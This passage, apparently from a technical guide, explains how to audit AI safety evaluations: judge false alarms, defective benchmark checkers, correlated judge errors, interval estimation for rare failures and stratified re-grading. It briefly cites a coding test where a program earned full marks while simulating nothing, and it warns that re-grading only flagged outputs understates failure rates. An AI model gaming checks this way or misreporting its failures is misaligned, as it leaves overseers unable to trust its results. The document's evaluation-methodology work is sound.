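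A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of responses it is tested on. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 attempts produce 100 harmful responses, 350 harmless ones that look harmful and 9,550 plain refusals. A judge flags 90 of the harmful responses, 280 of the lookalikes and no refusals. It would be right 55% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful responses and lookalikes. On all 10,000 responses, it would be right 97% of the time, but only 24% of the responses it flagged would be harmful.

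The study is therefore strong evidence that most of a judge's flags can be false when a model is under attack. It provides little evidence about misses, because humans did not label the harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed. The judges tested were also older trained judges, and none was a current frontier model.

### When one flag counts as a failure

False alarms do the most damage when a test makes many attempts at each request and counts the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the judge flags a safe output with probability f, and its false alarms are independent, then:

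probability of at least one false alarm in N safe attempts = 1 − (1 − f)^N

In the running case, the false-alarm rate f is 60 / 9,762, or 0.61%. The probability of at least one false alarm on a prompt is 6% with ten attempts, 46% with 100 and 99.8% with 1,000. A perfectly safe model given 1,000 prompts and ten attempts at each would therefore appear to fail on about 60 prompts. If the false alarms clustered on the same few prompts, fewer prompts would be affected.

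Misses matter less under this rule. If a model really failed on three of its 100 attempts, a judge with 58.8% sensitivity would still have a 93% chance of flagging at least one of them. So a judge that understates the failure rate per attempt can overstate it per prompt when any flag counts as a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state which rate they are reporting.

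The rule can also change which attack looks most effective. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's example, it had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest once the team multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision on that method. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. With 22% precision and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged response to 71% with five and 92% with ten. But a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request may wrongly flag the others for the same reason, so it is safer to have a person read the flagged responses until one proves unsafe or none are left.

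### Checkers that pass wrong work or fail right work

The simplest safety checker looks for refusal phrases and counts every other response as harmful. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, this kind of checker missed seven of the 48 harmful responses and flagged 27 harmless ones. In one of their examples, a request for fake news produces an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car, which the checker counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

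Searching for dangerous words has the opposite weakness, because it can flag a safe output that mentions a danger to warn about it. The checker in *SLBench* (2026), a test of how agents follow instructions, instead mainly examines files, command histories and other traces of what the agent did. It also requires positive evidence of an unsafe outcome, so an agent doesn't fail merely for less-than-ideal behavior.

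Checking what an agent did is still difficult. *Veritas* found defects in every benchmark below, four of which use checkers and one a judge.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near miss; in 24 more, the database check passes an agent that does nothing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted output |
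| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a corrupted output |
| MCP-Atlas (judge) | 500 | 72 change verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined "fail" verdicts on five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. About two-thirds of these errors came from graders that rejected acceptable work, and the rest from broken tasks, such as those needing a search engine that no longer worked. The audit did not cover "pass" verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often the benchmarks accepted wrong work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites evidence that tests can reject correct solutions even in benchmarks that humans have verified.

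When a test is defective, people tend to blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in a set of coding tests, 24 of which rejected correct work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Two of the defects accepted wrong work, and one of these allowed a program to get full marks for a fluid simulation when it simulated nothing and calculated its answers from formulas in the task description.

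All these benchmarks measure capability, where a developer has a reason to investigate correct work that the checker rejects, because each wrong rejection lowers the score. In a safety evaluation, the developer has the same reason to investigate false alarms, but less reason to look for unsafe outputs that the checker passed. Auditors should therefore look for these misses first, for example by running the checker on outputs known to be unsafe, much as *GameEngineBench* ran its checker on deliberately broken solutions.

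### A checker that flagged three of 168 responses

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* how to review a checker that flags very little. They examined nine test set-ups on a public leaderboard of AI agents for answers leaked through training data, web searches during the test or the test software. They confirmed leaks through the test software in four set-ups and could not rule out any of the three routes for any of the nine.

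They also asked whether two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, could reproduce bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, better than they could reproduce similar fixes from outside it. Their checker flagged a response if it contained at least one distinctive line of the real fix, ignoring spacing. It flagged three of 168 responses. Either the models rarely reproduced the fixes or the checker missed most of the responses that did, so two of the researchers reviewed a sample chosen to find misses.

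| Stratum | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: reviewed / available | GPT-4.1: reviewed / available | Probability of review | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flagged only by a looser checker | 6 / 6 | 4 / 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest overlap among the rest | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Random sample of the remainder | 20 / 61 | 20 / 64 | 0.328 and 0.313 | 3.05 and 3.20 |

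Each reviewed response is weighted by one divided by its probability of review, so each one from GPT-4.1's remainder counts as 3.2 responses. After setting aside two undecidable responses per model, the reviewers found two real reproductions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both of which the checker had missed. They found three by GPT-4.1, and the checker had caught one of them.

The checker's unweighted sensitivity for GPT-4.1 is one in three, or 33%, but Yang and colleagues' weighted estimate is 19%. The difference implies that one of the two misses came from the random sample:

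weighted sensitivity = 1 / (1 + 1 + 3.20) = 19%

Both figures are imprecise. The 95% intervals for the unweighted sensitivities run from 0% to 84% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 1% to 91% for GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues had decided not to draw conclusions from the checker unless the review showed it was sensitive enough, so they left the question of reproduction open and did not treat three flags in 168 as evidence that reproduction is rare.

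Both of the checker's flags for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false alarms. An earlier test had compared responses with fixes for the wrong tasks and produced no false alarms, so passing that artificial test did not show that the checker's flags on real cases were reliable. The reviewers knew which stratum each response came from, including whether the checker had flagged it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the labels towards the checker's verdicts.

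### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing between two responses. On 400 general comparisons, the three averaged 92% accuracy, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, they averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

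A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

On the safety comparisons, ρ was 0.60, so three judges gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Adding weaker open models helped because their errors overlapped less with those of the frontier models. A panel of six frontier and five open models gave about as much information on the safety data as 3.1 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time.

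*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern when nine models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated another model's most confident errors in 30 to 36 of 36 verdicts on most datasets, compared with an expected 14 to 20.

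Suppose the developer in the running case adds a second judge, also with 58.8% sensitivity. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would catch about 58 of the 98 unsafe outputs that the first judge missed. With a correlation of 0.60 between their errors on unsafe outputs, it would catch only about 23. The other 75 would have two "safe" verdicts, so their incorrect labels would look better supported than before.

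### What a disagreement tells an auditor

A judge and a checker usually examine different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than two judges are. When they disagree on whether an output is safe or unsafe, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 90 outputs, they have made at least 90 errors between them, and one of them has made at least 45. The total could be higher, because both could be wrong on any number of the outputs they agree about.

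Checking the responses that graders disagree on can also be a good way to find harmful ones. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, eight graders agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses and split on the other 112. Those 112 contained 39 of the 48 harmful responses, whereas a random 112 would have contained about five. All eight graders passed 918 responses, and at most three of those were harmful, since one grader missed only three harmful responses in total. This result depends on one person's labels and on graders that worked in quite different ways. A panel of similar judges would probably have unanimously passed more harmful responses.

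When the checker and the judge disagree, which one flagged the output suggests what to look for. If only the checker flagged it, the checker may have matched a word in a warning or a refusal. If only the judge flagged an agent's transcript, the agent may have done something harmful that the checker doesn't look for, or the agent may have encountered malicious instructions without carrying them out. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports an audit in which every judge error found was of this last kind. The judge had reported a successful attack although the required effect had not occurred.

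A person who settles a disagreement between two graders needs the same evidence that both graders had, and so does a judge that reviews a checker. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two AI judges found 14 and 10 cases in which a grader had wrongly rejected an agent's work, but only 8 and 6 when they couldn't see the screenshots.

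## How many outputs to grade

How many outputs an auditor needs to grade depends on the purpose of the audit. In the running case, 500 correct labels would estimate the failure rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. If all 500 outputs were safe, that would support a claim that the rate is below 0.6%. A sample of 500 would almost certainly include some of the 238 unsafe outputs, but it would have a 60% chance of missing a type of failure that occurred only ten times. If one version of the model had half the failure rate of another, grading 500 outputs from each would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

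These figures apply only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look clear requires different methods. For now, the calculations also treat every label as correct.

### Estimating a failure rate

The textbook 95% interval for a rate p, estimated from n outputs, is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For 12 unsafe outputs in 500, this gives 2.4% ± 1.3 points, or 1.1% to 3.7%. The formula assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve centred on the true rate. This normal approximation is poor when failures are rare. If the sample contains no unsafe outputs, the interval has zero width, and if it contains one to three in 500, the lower end is negative.

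Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It can contain the true rate much less often when that rate is low. A random sample of 50 outputs from the running case would have a 30% chance of containing no unsafe ones, and the interval would then run from 0% to 0%.

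With 500 outputs, the textbook interval contains the true rate in about 94% of samples. It lies entirely below the true rate in about 5% and entirely above it in 1%, so when it misses, it usually understates the rate, which favours the developer.

The Wilson interval fixes most of this by calculating the margin of error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

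[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The effect is similar to adding two safe and two unsafe outputs to the sample, which pulls the interval away from zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true unsafe rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing no more unsafe outputs than the auditor found. Its lower end is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least that many.

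| Unsafe outputs in 500 | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 1 | −0.2% to 0.6% | 0.04% to 1.1% | 0.01% to 1.1% |
| 12 | 1.1% to 3.7% | 1.4% to 4.1% | 1.2% to 4.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals are often wider than necessary. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, considers either reasonable. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent outputs, which is probably worth a little extra width when a release decision depends on the result.

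To plan a sample, the auditor can rearrange the textbook formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Estimating a rate of 2.38% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,570 labels, and halving that margin would take four times as many. Kappa requires a separate calculation, given earlier. So does the judge's sensitivity, which is measured only on unsafe outputs. By Anglin's figures, measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten points takes 61 unsafe outputs. The auditor in the running case would have to label about 2,560 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

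### When the auditor finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs are all safe is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 500 clean outputs, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6%. This is lower than the 0.74% in the table above because the rule gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end.

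| Claim | Clean outputs needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 500 outputs are all clean if the true rate is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 0.7% |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 61% |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with eight public test suites. Seven have enough prompts to support a claim of "below 1%", but none has enough for "below 0.1%", since the largest has 2,100.

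Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning no failures found, favours a safer model over a less safe one. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% failure rate as from one with a 1% rate, so it is good evidence for the safer model. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence. For failures that rare, a developer should publish the upper limit on the failure rate as well as saying that testers found no failures.

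Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 outputs if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to trained control policies, notes that the required sample grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit.

Planning for exactly 299 outputs is therefore risky. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would have only a 22% chance of producing 299 outputs with no failures. To have an 80% chance of showing that this model is below the limit, the auditor would need to grade about 1,940 outputs and allow up to 12 failures.

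### The scoring rate

The scoring rate is the fraction of all outputs that anyone grades. It is 5% when an auditor grades 500 out of 10,000. That may sound low, but the precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of outputs graded, not the fraction. The fraction enters only through the finite-population correction, which multiplies the standard error by:

√[(N − n) / (N − 1)]

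N is the number of outputs on the list and n is the number graded. If the auditor grades 500 of 10,000 outputs, the correction is 0.97, so it makes little difference unless the auditor grades a large part of the list.

| Outputs on the list | Outputs graded | Scoring rate | Margin of error at a 2.38% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | ±1.30 points |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | ±1.34 points |
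| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | ±0.30 points |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | ±0.42 points |

The fraction matters much more when the purpose is to find rare cases. If the list contains D unsafe outputs and the auditor grades a random fraction f of it, then:

probability of missing them all ≈ (1 − f)^D

Suppose a list contains 20 unsafe outputs. If an auditor grades 1,000 outputs from a list of 10,000, the scoring rate is 10%, and the probability of missing all 20 is 0.9^20 = 12%. If the auditor grades 1,000 from a list of 100,000, unsafe outputs are a tenth as common, the scoring rate is 1%, and the probability of missing all 20 rises to 0.99^20 = 82%.

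To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the auditor would have to grade about 1,390 of the 10,000 outputs, or 14%. If the auditor can grade only 500, a type of failure has to occur about 58 times in the full list before a random sample is 95% likely to include an example. An auditor who finds no failures of a particular type in 500 outputs should therefore not report that the type is absent.

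### Outputs that share a prompt

The formulas so far treat outputs as independent, but ten attempts at the same prompt often succeed or fail together. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if one attempt's result gives no information about the others, and 1 if all attempts at a prompt always have the same result. With m attempts per prompt:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

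The denominator is called the design effect. For 500 outputs from 50 prompts with ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5, so the 500 outputs carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. If none of the 500 were failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 3.3% instead of 0.6%. Extra attempts add very little at this point, because even with unlimited attempts, 50 prompts would equal at most 50 / 0.5 = 100 independent outputs.

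The remedy is to spread the sample over more prompts. Suppose again that the 10,000 outputs are ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts. If the auditor picks 500 outputs individually at random, the ordinary formulas are valid for the failure rate among the 10,000, however strongly attempts at the same prompt are correlated. If the auditor instead picks 50 prompts at random and grades all ten attempts at each, the design effect applies in full. If the claim also covers prompts outside the 1,000, grading one attempt at each of 500 random prompts is better than either method.

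When clustering is unavoidable, the usual confidence intervals need adjusting. Anglin replaces n with the effective sample size in the Wilson formula and reduces it slightly further to allow for the small number of clusters. In simulations of a classifier that was right about 90% of the time, this gave coverage close to 95%. Kaur advises against using an effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage across the small samples they tested. With failures as rare as 2%, ρ would be hard to estimate from 50 prompts, because only a few of them might contain any failures.

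It can also be unclear whether a published failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one response was harmful, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

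Sampling several responses to each prompt is worthwhile when the claim is about individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, the verdict on a single response matched the majority verdict on 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and reaching 95% agreement took at least three responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little improvement in estimates of each prompt's failure rate beyond about 20 to 50 attempts. Fifty attempts can still miss rare failures, since a prompt that causes a failure in 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of causing none in 50.

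### The fixed list and the wider set of prompts

If the auditor re-graded all 10,000 outputs perfectly, the failure rate for those outputs would have no sampling error, but a claim about similar prompts would still be uncertain. With ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same prompt, the 10,000 outputs give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, so the margin of error for that claim would be about 0.7 percentage points.

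NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. The standard error is commonly calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for generalized accuracy, but it makes the confidence interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from sampling the questions when the benchmark's questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

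NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability. On results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but required more assumptions about the data.

Mixed-effects models can also show whether more prompts or more attempts at each prompt would help. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their results varied more from question to question on the table task, but more between attempts at the same question on the fallacies task. An evaluator would gain more from extra questions on the table task, while extra attempts would help more on the fallacies task than on the table task.

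A claim about a model can generalize over scaffolds as well as prompts. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions, and the two together make up an AI agent. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how reliably benchmarks rank agents. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The main limit was the number of scaffolds, since the nine benchmarks on one of the two leaderboards studied used only two or three each. These are capability tests, but a developer who measures a failure rate with one scaffold and claims that it applies to the model in general has the same problem.

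### Comparing two models

Detecting a difference usually takes far more outputs than bounding one model's failure rate. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent outputs needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If a new version of the model cut the failure rate from 2.38% to 1.19%, the auditor would need about 1,940 outputs from each version to detect the change. Kaur calculates that a cut from 1% to 0.5% would take 4,670, or 3,679 if the auditor tests only for an improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that cut is 23%.

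Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, for models that get about half of them right. Without pairing, two scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

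When failures are rare, the gain from pairing depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap. If the new version failed only on prompts where the old one also failed, about 650 prompts would be enough to detect the halving in the running example. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, pairing would barely reduce the number of prompts needed.

### When the grader misses failures

A clean result is weaker evidence if the grader can miss unsafe outputs. If it catches a share s of them, it flags a random output as a real failure with probability p × s, so the upper limit becomes:

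p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

At the running case's sensitivity of 58.8%, the limit would be 1.0% instead of 0.6% for 500 outputs with no real failures flagged, and 0.05% instead of 0.03% for 10,000. But the sensitivity is an estimate. If the auditor had seen the judge catch seven of 12 unsafe outputs, the true sensitivity could be as low as 32%, which would raise the limit for 10,000 outputs to 0.09%. And if the judge never recognizes a particular type of failure, the lack of flags sets no limit on how often that type occurs.

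The formula applies when the judge flags nothing, or when people have reviewed every flag and found only false alarms. The judge in the running case would flag about 60 of 10,000 outputs even if the model were perfectly safe. If it flagged none, the auditor should suspect a fault in the grading software before attributing the result to the model's safety.

When the judge does flag outputs, its bias sets a minimum for the total error, no matter how many outputs it scores. The table shows this for a developer who keeps collecting outputs like those in the running case.

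| Outputs scored by the judge | Typical random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.63 points | −0.38 points | 0.73 points |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | −0.38 points | 0.41 points |
| 100,000 | 0.04 points | −0.38 points | 0.38 points |

Total error here is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared random error. The judge's rate from 10,000 outputs has a lower total error than an estimate from 500 correct labels, which would typically be off by 0.68 points. But the developer can't know that without labels, and the bias would be different for another model. Combining the judge's verdicts with the labels can be more accurate than using either alone.

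A single figure for total error can also hide a growing bias. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a method for choosing which outputs to label overstated a classifier's accuracy by more and more as the number of labels rose from 60 to 100. Its total error barely changed because the random error shrank as the bias grew.

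The judge's errors also make models harder to compare. Detecting the halving from 2.38% to 1.19% would require 1,940 outputs per version with correct labels but about 5,300 with the judge's verdicts, even if the judge had the same error rates on both versions.

### More outputs or more judge calls

A developer with a fixed budget of judge calls can score many outputs once or fewer outputs several times. For estimating a failure rate, the random error depends on both choices:

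variance = (variance between outputs) / N + (variance between calls) / (N × R)

Here N is the number of outputs and R is the number of calls per output. The total number of calls, N × R, is fixed, so the second term stays the same however the developer divides them. The first term is smallest when every call goes to a new output. If a tenth of the variance in the judge's verdicts came from randomness between calls, scoring 10,000 outputs once each would give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, while scoring 909 outputs 11 times each would give 0.44.

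Grading the same output again makes more sense once the developer runs out of new outputs, or if producing one costs much more than judging an existing one. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split between new items and repeat grades from how much the items differ and how noisy the judge's calls are. In an experiment by Messing, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan was to use all 200 available items before adding different wordings of the prompt.

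Spreading the calls over several judges can reduce the bias that differs between them. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench and graded one another's answers. With one answer per question and one judge, the judge's general leniency or strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. Rotating the judges in a fixed order cancelled these differences without extra calls. With five calls per question, the top-ranked model under rotation differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of trials, compared with 51% when a single judge did all the grading. Rotation doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

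Sometimes the developer needs an accurate score for every output, not just an accurate average, for example to decide which outputs to investigate. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose giving more calls to the outputs on which the judge is least consistent:

1. The program scores every output the same number of times and estimates how much each one's scores vary.
2. It divides a cautiously high estimate of each output's variance by the number of calls that output has received so far.
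3. It makes the next call on the output with the highest result, updates the estimates and repeats until the budget runs out.

In a test of this approach on 1,000 responses with two small judge models, the largest error in any response's average score was about the same after 50,000 calls as after 100,000 calls spread evenly. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different costs and levels of noise.

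The savings may not carry over to a safety evaluation. The program used about 20 calls per response before it began giving some responses more calls than others, which would mean 200,000 calls in the running case. The method also assumes that a judge's errors average out to zero over repeated calls. If the judge consistently passes a certain kind of unsafe output, its scores for those outputs will hardly vary, so the program will give them few extra calls.

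## Which outputs to re-grade on a fixed budget

An auditor with a budget of 500 re-grades can use them to look for the judge's errors or to estimate the failure rate, and the best outputs to re-grade depend on the aim. Errors are easiest to find among suspicious outputs, such as those on which two judges disagree. To estimate a rate, the auditor has to give every output a known, nonzero chance of selection, so that the re-graded outputs can represent the rest. Those chances need not be equal, so one sample can serve both aims if suspicious outputs are given a higher chance.

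### What re-grading only the flagged outputs hides

Suppose the auditor in the running case re-grades all 200 flagged outputs and no others. The raters find 140 unsafe and 60 safe, so the judge's precision is exactly 70%. They never see the 98 unsafe outputs that the judge passed, so the judge appears to have caught every unsafe output, a sensitivity of 100%. If the developer then removes the 60 false alarms, the reported failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.4%, further from the true 2.38%. Re-grading only flagged outputs can never raise the rate, so an auditor should be wary of a developer who proposes it.

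Statisticians call this verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983 for medical tests. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients who test positive, so a test seems to miss fewer cases than it does. Choi and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when a model's confidence determines which of its answers people check.

The error is milder when the auditor re-grades both groups but ignores their different chances of selection. In a sample of 100 flagged and 400 unflagged outputs, the raters would find about 70 unsafe outputs in the first group and four in the second. Unweighted, these counts give a sensitivity of 70 / 74 = 95% and a failure rate of 74 / 500 = 14.8%. But each flagged output in the sample represents two on the list, and each unflagged one represents 24.5. Weighting the counts accordingly gives the correct sensitivity,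 140 / (140 + 98) = 59%, and the correct failure rate, 238 / 10,000 = 2.38%.

Published audits differ in whether their samples can be used to estimate a rate for the whole evaluation. *DailySafe* drew its 300 conversations at random from the main evaluation, so its judge's 10.3% error rate on safety applies to the whole evaluation, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 14%. Park and colleagues sampled more heavily from responses on which judges disagreed, and they warn that the share of each label in their sample does not estimate how often attacks succeed. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, balances safe and unsafe actions in its human audit so that the more common class does not dominate the accuracy figure. Balancing is a sensible way to study a judge, but the resulting accuracy does not apply to the full set of outputs.

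### Splitting the list by the judge's verdict

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the list into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If group h contains N_h of the N outputs, and a share p_h of the n_h outputs sampled from it are unsafe, then:

estimated rate = sum of (N_h / N) × p_h

variance = sum of (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h

The standard error is the square root of the variance. A simple random sample of 500 outputs has a standard error of 0.66 percentage points. Re-grading 100 flagged and 400 unflagged outputs instead lowers it to 0.48 points. A simple random sample would need about 910 outputs to reach the same standard error.

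Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, which makes up 98% of the list. The auditor expects to find about four unsafe outputs there but could easily find two or six, and each one adds a quarter of a percentage point to the estimated overall rate. The estimate for the flagged group is uncertain too, but it adds less than 0.07 points to the error in the overall rate because the group is only 2% of the list. Re-grading all 200 flagged outputs would remove that error but leave only 300 labels for the unflagged group, and the standard error of the overall rate would rise to 0.55 percentage points.

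The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the split that gives the lowest variance:

n_h = n × N_h × S_h / sum of (N_k × S_k), where S_h = √[p_h × (1 − p_h)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups. A group gets more labels if it is larger or its outputs vary more, and for yes-or-no labels S is highest when half the outputs are unsafe. Here S is 0.46 for flagged outputs and 0.10 for unflagged ones, so the formula gives the flagged group about 4.6 times as many labels per output. But there are 49 times as many unflagged outputs, so the flagged group gets 43 labels and the unflagged group gets 457. The standard error is 0.46, barely lower than with a split of 100 and 400, so the auditor doesn't need to get the split exactly right.

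### Adding a second signal

The only way to do much better is to divide the unflagged outputs. Suppose a second signal, such as another judge's scores, marks 800 of them as suspicious, and 80 of these (10%) are unsafe. The other 9,000 contain the remaining 18 unsafe outputs, a rate of 0.2%. Neyman's formula now assigns 62 labels to the flagged outputs, 164 to the suspicious ones and 274 to the rest. The standard error falls to 0.31, about the same as with 2,000 random re-grades.

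| How the auditor spends 500 re-grades | Judge's misses found, on average | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 5 | 0.66 points |
| 200 flagged, 300 unflagged | 3 | 0.55 points |
| 100 flagged, 400 unflagged | 4 | 0.48 points |
| 43 flagged, 457 unflagged | 5 | 0.46 points |
| 62 flagged, 164 suspicious, 274 others | 17 | 0.31 points |
| 500 suspicious | 50 | No estimate possible |

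The last two rows show how much the aims conflict. Re-grading only suspicious outputs finds three times as many misses, but gives the auditor no information about the other 9,000 outputs.

The standard error calculated from the sample could be well below 0.31, because the 274 labels from the group of 9,000 have a 57% chance of including no unsafe outputs. In that case, the variance formula would assign the group zero variance and give an overall standard error of 0.19. But by the rule of three, 274 clean outputs are consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 1.1% in that group, or about 98 unsafe outputs, which would add one percentage point to the overall rate. If the other two groups gave their expected results, the estimate would be 2.2%, and the upper limit should be at least 3.2%. That is still lower than the 4.1% from a typical random sample of 500, but the improvement is much smaller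 than the standard errors suggest.

An auditor who mainly wants a low upper limit can move labels into the large group. Re-grading 40 flagged, 60 suspicious and 400 other outputs raises the standard error to 0.38, but it lowers the upper limit on errors missed in the large group to about 0.7 points if the auditor finds none there.

### Choosing the split when the failure rates are unknown

Neyman's formula uses each group's failure rate, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which it was right 80.54% of the time. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, combining bands until each had at least 25 answers, and repeated every simulated audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) was:

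- 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each band;
- 2.46 points with numbers proportional to each band's size;
- 2.41 points with the ideal Neyman split, which requires knowing all the answers in advance.

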